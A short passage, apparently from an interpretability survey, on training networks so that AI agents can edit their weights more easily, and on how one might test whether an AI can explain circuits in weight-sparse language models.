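Researchers have also started to train networks so that AI agents can edit them more easily afterward. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) does this by rehearsing the agents' edits during training. It aims to make networks easier to edit, whereas weight sparsity is meant to make their computation easier to follow.

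No published study appears to have tested whether an AI system can explain a whole circuit in a trained weight-sparse language model. Gao and colleagues' released models would make such a test possible, but explanations of their string-closing and bracket-counting circuits are already public, so an AI system might recall those instead of working them out. The test would therefore need new circuits. The explanation would also have to predict the unpruned model's errors, because an AI system could describe one of Drori's misleading circuits perfectly and still be wrong about the model.
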